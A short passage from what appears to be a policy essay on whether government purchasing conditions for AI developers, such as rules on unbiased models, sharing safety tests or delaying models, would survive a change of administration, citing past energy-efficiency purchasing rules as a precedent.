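Developers also have to consider whether a condition will outlast the administration that wrote it. The rules on unbiased models, for example, are due to expire in December 2027. A developer that expects a condition to disappear within two years has little reason to reorganize its testing or delay its most important model, and might instead refuse and wait.

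Some purchasing rules have survived a change of party. President Clinton, a Democrat, and President Bush, a Republican, both told agencies to buy equipment that used little power when idle, a requirement that cost manufacturers very little to meet. A requirement to share safety tests might last for the same reason if developers made sharing them part of their ordinary work. A requirement to delay models, however, would give every developer that was losing sales a reason to ask the next president to remove it.
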